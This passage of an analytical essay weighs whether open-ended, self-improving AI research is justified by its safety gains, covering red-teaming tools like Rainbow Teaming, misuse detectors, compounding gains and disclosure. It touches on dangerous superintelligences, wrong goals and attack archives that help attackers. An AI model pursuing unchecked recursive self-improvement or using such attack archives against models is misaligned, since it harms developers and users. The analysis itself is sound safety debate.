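Recursive can't defend its future work by saying that open-ended methods add little to frontier capabilities, so even modest safety gains justify the research. An outsider can make that argument about the work so far, but Recursive expects these methods to be the fastest path to superintelligence. It needs the safety gains to grow with the capability gains, or it has to rely on Clune's other two reasons.

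His co-founder Richard Socher argued in an interview with Thought Economics that having several superintelligences would drive the net risk of catastrophe towards zero. This depends on whether the well-behaved systems can stop a dangerous one. Otherwise, adding systems would increase the risk. If each of five systems had an independent 5% chance of turning dangerous, the chance that at least one did would be 23%.

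The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the paper by Hughes and colleagues, refers to Stanisław Lem's "information barrier". This is the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb. By the standard in Rocktäschel's earlier paper, getting past that barrier safely would mean explaining discoveries to people as fast as the system makes them.

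### Three premises

Clune doesn't rest his case on the safety uses alone. For them to justify the research without help from his other reasons, three premises have to be true:

1. The safety gains are real.
2. They depend on this research.
3. They outweigh the added speed of capability progress.

To show that the safety gains are real, researchers would need to test a frontier model before and after applying the method and find that it does less harm afterward, even when attackers adapt, without refusing more harmless requests. Rainbow Teaming comes closest with its fresh search for attacks against a hardened model, but that model was smaller than a frontier model.

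It is harder to show that the safety uses depend on this research, because "this research" can mean a narrow programme or a broad one. A developer can run Rainbow Teaming with an algorithm from 2015 and an existing language model. Even if good red teaming needed an archive, that would justify research on red teaming, but not building self-improving AI. Justifying the broader programme would require a safety tool that only the capability work could have produced. AlphaEvolve is a candidate, since Google DeepMind built it for other purposes before using it on misuse detectors, but people designed detectors that were just as good.

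Defenders can answer that nobody knows in advance which capability research will help safety. MAP-Elites and regret-based training, for example, both began as ways to get better robots and agents. This argument is a reasonable case for basic research, but a weaker one for a particular project to scale up self-improvement, because the project's expected effect on capabilities is much larger.

The last premise needs a way to trade safety against speed. Let k be the share of the total risk from advanced AI that one more year of preparation would remove, and suppose the research makes advanced AI arrive t days sooner. If the benefit of preparation is proportional to time, the safety tools have to remove a share of the risk greater than

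k · t / 365.

If k is 10%, which is purely an assumption, a safety tool that removes 0.04% of the risk offsets a gain worth 1.6 days, like the faster kernel for training Gemini. A project with a 5% chance of bringing advanced AI forward by a year brings it forward by 18 days on average, so its safety tools must remove 0.5% of the risk to offset that. Small efficiency gains are therefore much easier to offset than ambitious projects, but nobody has measured what share of the risk any of these tools removes, and it could be zero.

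Clune might reject the calculation because it counts faster AI progress only as a harm. If advanced AI would cure diseases, developing it sooner would also save lives. That is a serious consideration, but someone who accepts it can justify the research by those benefits and doesn't need the safety uses.

### Gains that would have come anyway

Some of AlphaEvolve's savings would probably have come without it, and critics can say the same about the safety tools' benefits. Meta had other sources of adversarial prompts, and S-GFN found varied attacks without a grid. Anyone who discounts the capability gains for this reason has to discount the safety gains too.

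The discount for work that companies would have done anyway may be smaller for safety than for capabilities. Faster kernels save companies money, so companies would look for them even without academic research. They have less commercial reason to look for failures that customers may never notice, so a safety method might have taken longer to appear without that research. Training on high-regret tasks to correct wrong goals is the best candidate for such a method, though it has worked only in small mazes. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks, since public embarrassment gives companies a reason to look for them.

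Clune believes that self-improving AI is inevitable, which is a stronger version of the argument that "it would have come anyway". Even if he is right, the date matters, because a project that brings self-improving AI forward by a year leaves everyone a year less to prepare. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports that Clune puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five, so the date could still shift considerably.

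Inevitability also depends partly on what people expect. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses the decision to start recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor, as a game between two parties facing the same choice. If each would start only because it expected the other to, both might prefer an agreement that neither will start. Clune can reply that such an agreement is unlikely, and that a careful developer does more good inside the race than outside it. To support the second claim, Recursive would have to show that its safety work differs from what its competitors would do. It has so far published little about any of its methods.

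### Small gains that compound

A 1% saving looks trivial on its own, but critics worry that it could help produce the next saving. Suppose each gain leads to a further gain r times as large. An initial gain of 1% then adds up to

1% × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1% / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. At r = 0.1 the total is 1.1%, and at r = 0.9 it is 10%. At r = 1 or more the sum has no limit. The size of the first gain therefore matters much less than r, which no developer has published for an open-ended system.

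Socher makes a similar distinction in the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely*. He says that asking AI to make some other system better is "just improvement", whereas recursive self-improvement would automate the whole process of having, implementing and validating research ideas. By this standard, AlphaEvolve's kernel is ordinary improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrote their own code, comes closer to recursive self-improvement, but it is only limited evidence that such improvements compound.

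The evidence that AI research in general is compounding is much stronger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's finding that Anthropic's progress showed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The size of the acceleration is less certain, since METR's estimate of roughly a doubling falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). These estimates don't isolate the effect of open-ended search, but they make its potential effect more important, because a method that fed into an already accelerating process would have a larger effect than the same method in 2024.

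Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak in June that people still decide which code the AI should improve, and that AI isn't good enough at judging its own results. If an AI can't tell a good change from a bad one, the loop may stop after a single round. This supports a low r for now, but better evaluators would remove this limit. Researchers are working hard on better evaluators for both capability and safety.

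Safety gains can compound too, since a better language model is also a better attacker for red teaming and a better judge of the results. But they tend to lose value sooner than capability gains. A faster kernel keeps its speed as long as the company uses the same hardware and matrix shapes. A collection of attacks loses value when the developer trains a new model or when attackers find an attack outside it, so developers have to keep repeating the work.

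### One tool with two uses

AlphaEvolve and Automated Capability Discovery can each advance both safety and capability, and Rainbow Teaming's archive is as useful to someone attacking a model as to a developer hardening it. Whether such tools contribute more to safety or to capability depends on who uses them and for what.

Defenders of the research can use this to support their case, because developers who care about safety can choose the safe uses. Ecoffet and colleagues point to computer security, where researchers try to disclose vulnerabilities responsibly. A red team could likewise report its attacks to the affected developer first and publish them after a fix. This works for a list of attacks but less well for a general search program, which anyone can apply to a new problem by writing a new evaluator.

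A company's intentions are also poor evidence of how it will use such a program. Recursive plans to begin with AI that improves AI, and Amazon's press release describes its system as conducting experiments on how to improve itself safely. Outsiders can't tell whether safety is a major or occasional use of the system without knowing what share of its experiments test safety and what share try to make it more capable.

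### Comparing compute with error rates

Even with full information, safety gains would be harder to total than capability gains. A company can add the compute saved by a kernel to the compute saved by a scheduler and put a price on the total. But there is no common unit for combining a drop in one attack search's success with an improvement in a detector's error rate, because the tests cover different dangers and count different things.

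A detector's error rate is also hard to convert into an estimate of harm prevented. Suppose a better detector halves the share of attacks it misses, from 20% to 10%. Half as many attackers get through if each tries once, but if each makes ten independent attempts, the share who succeed at least once falls only from 89% to 65%. The benefit also depends on how many attackers there are and how much damage each successful attack does, which the developer may not know.

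This imbalance can make capability gains look more solid, because they can be valued in money, but it can also make safety gains look far larger than they are. A drop from 92% to 0.3% sounds more impressive than a 1% speedup, even when the drop was measured with 300 prompts on a small model.

Disclosure is incomplete for both capability and safety uses. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public. The stated reason is still a good one for safety, since publishing exactly how a method speeds up research could help other developers speed up theirs. Developers have a similar reason to hide the details of a misuse detector from the people it is meant to catch.

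A developer could publish some figures while revealing little. It could report the total compute that open-ended search saved across a training run without describing the code. It could also report how often adaptive attacks succeeded before and after hardening, and how a simpler method performed with the same budget, without publishing any prompts.
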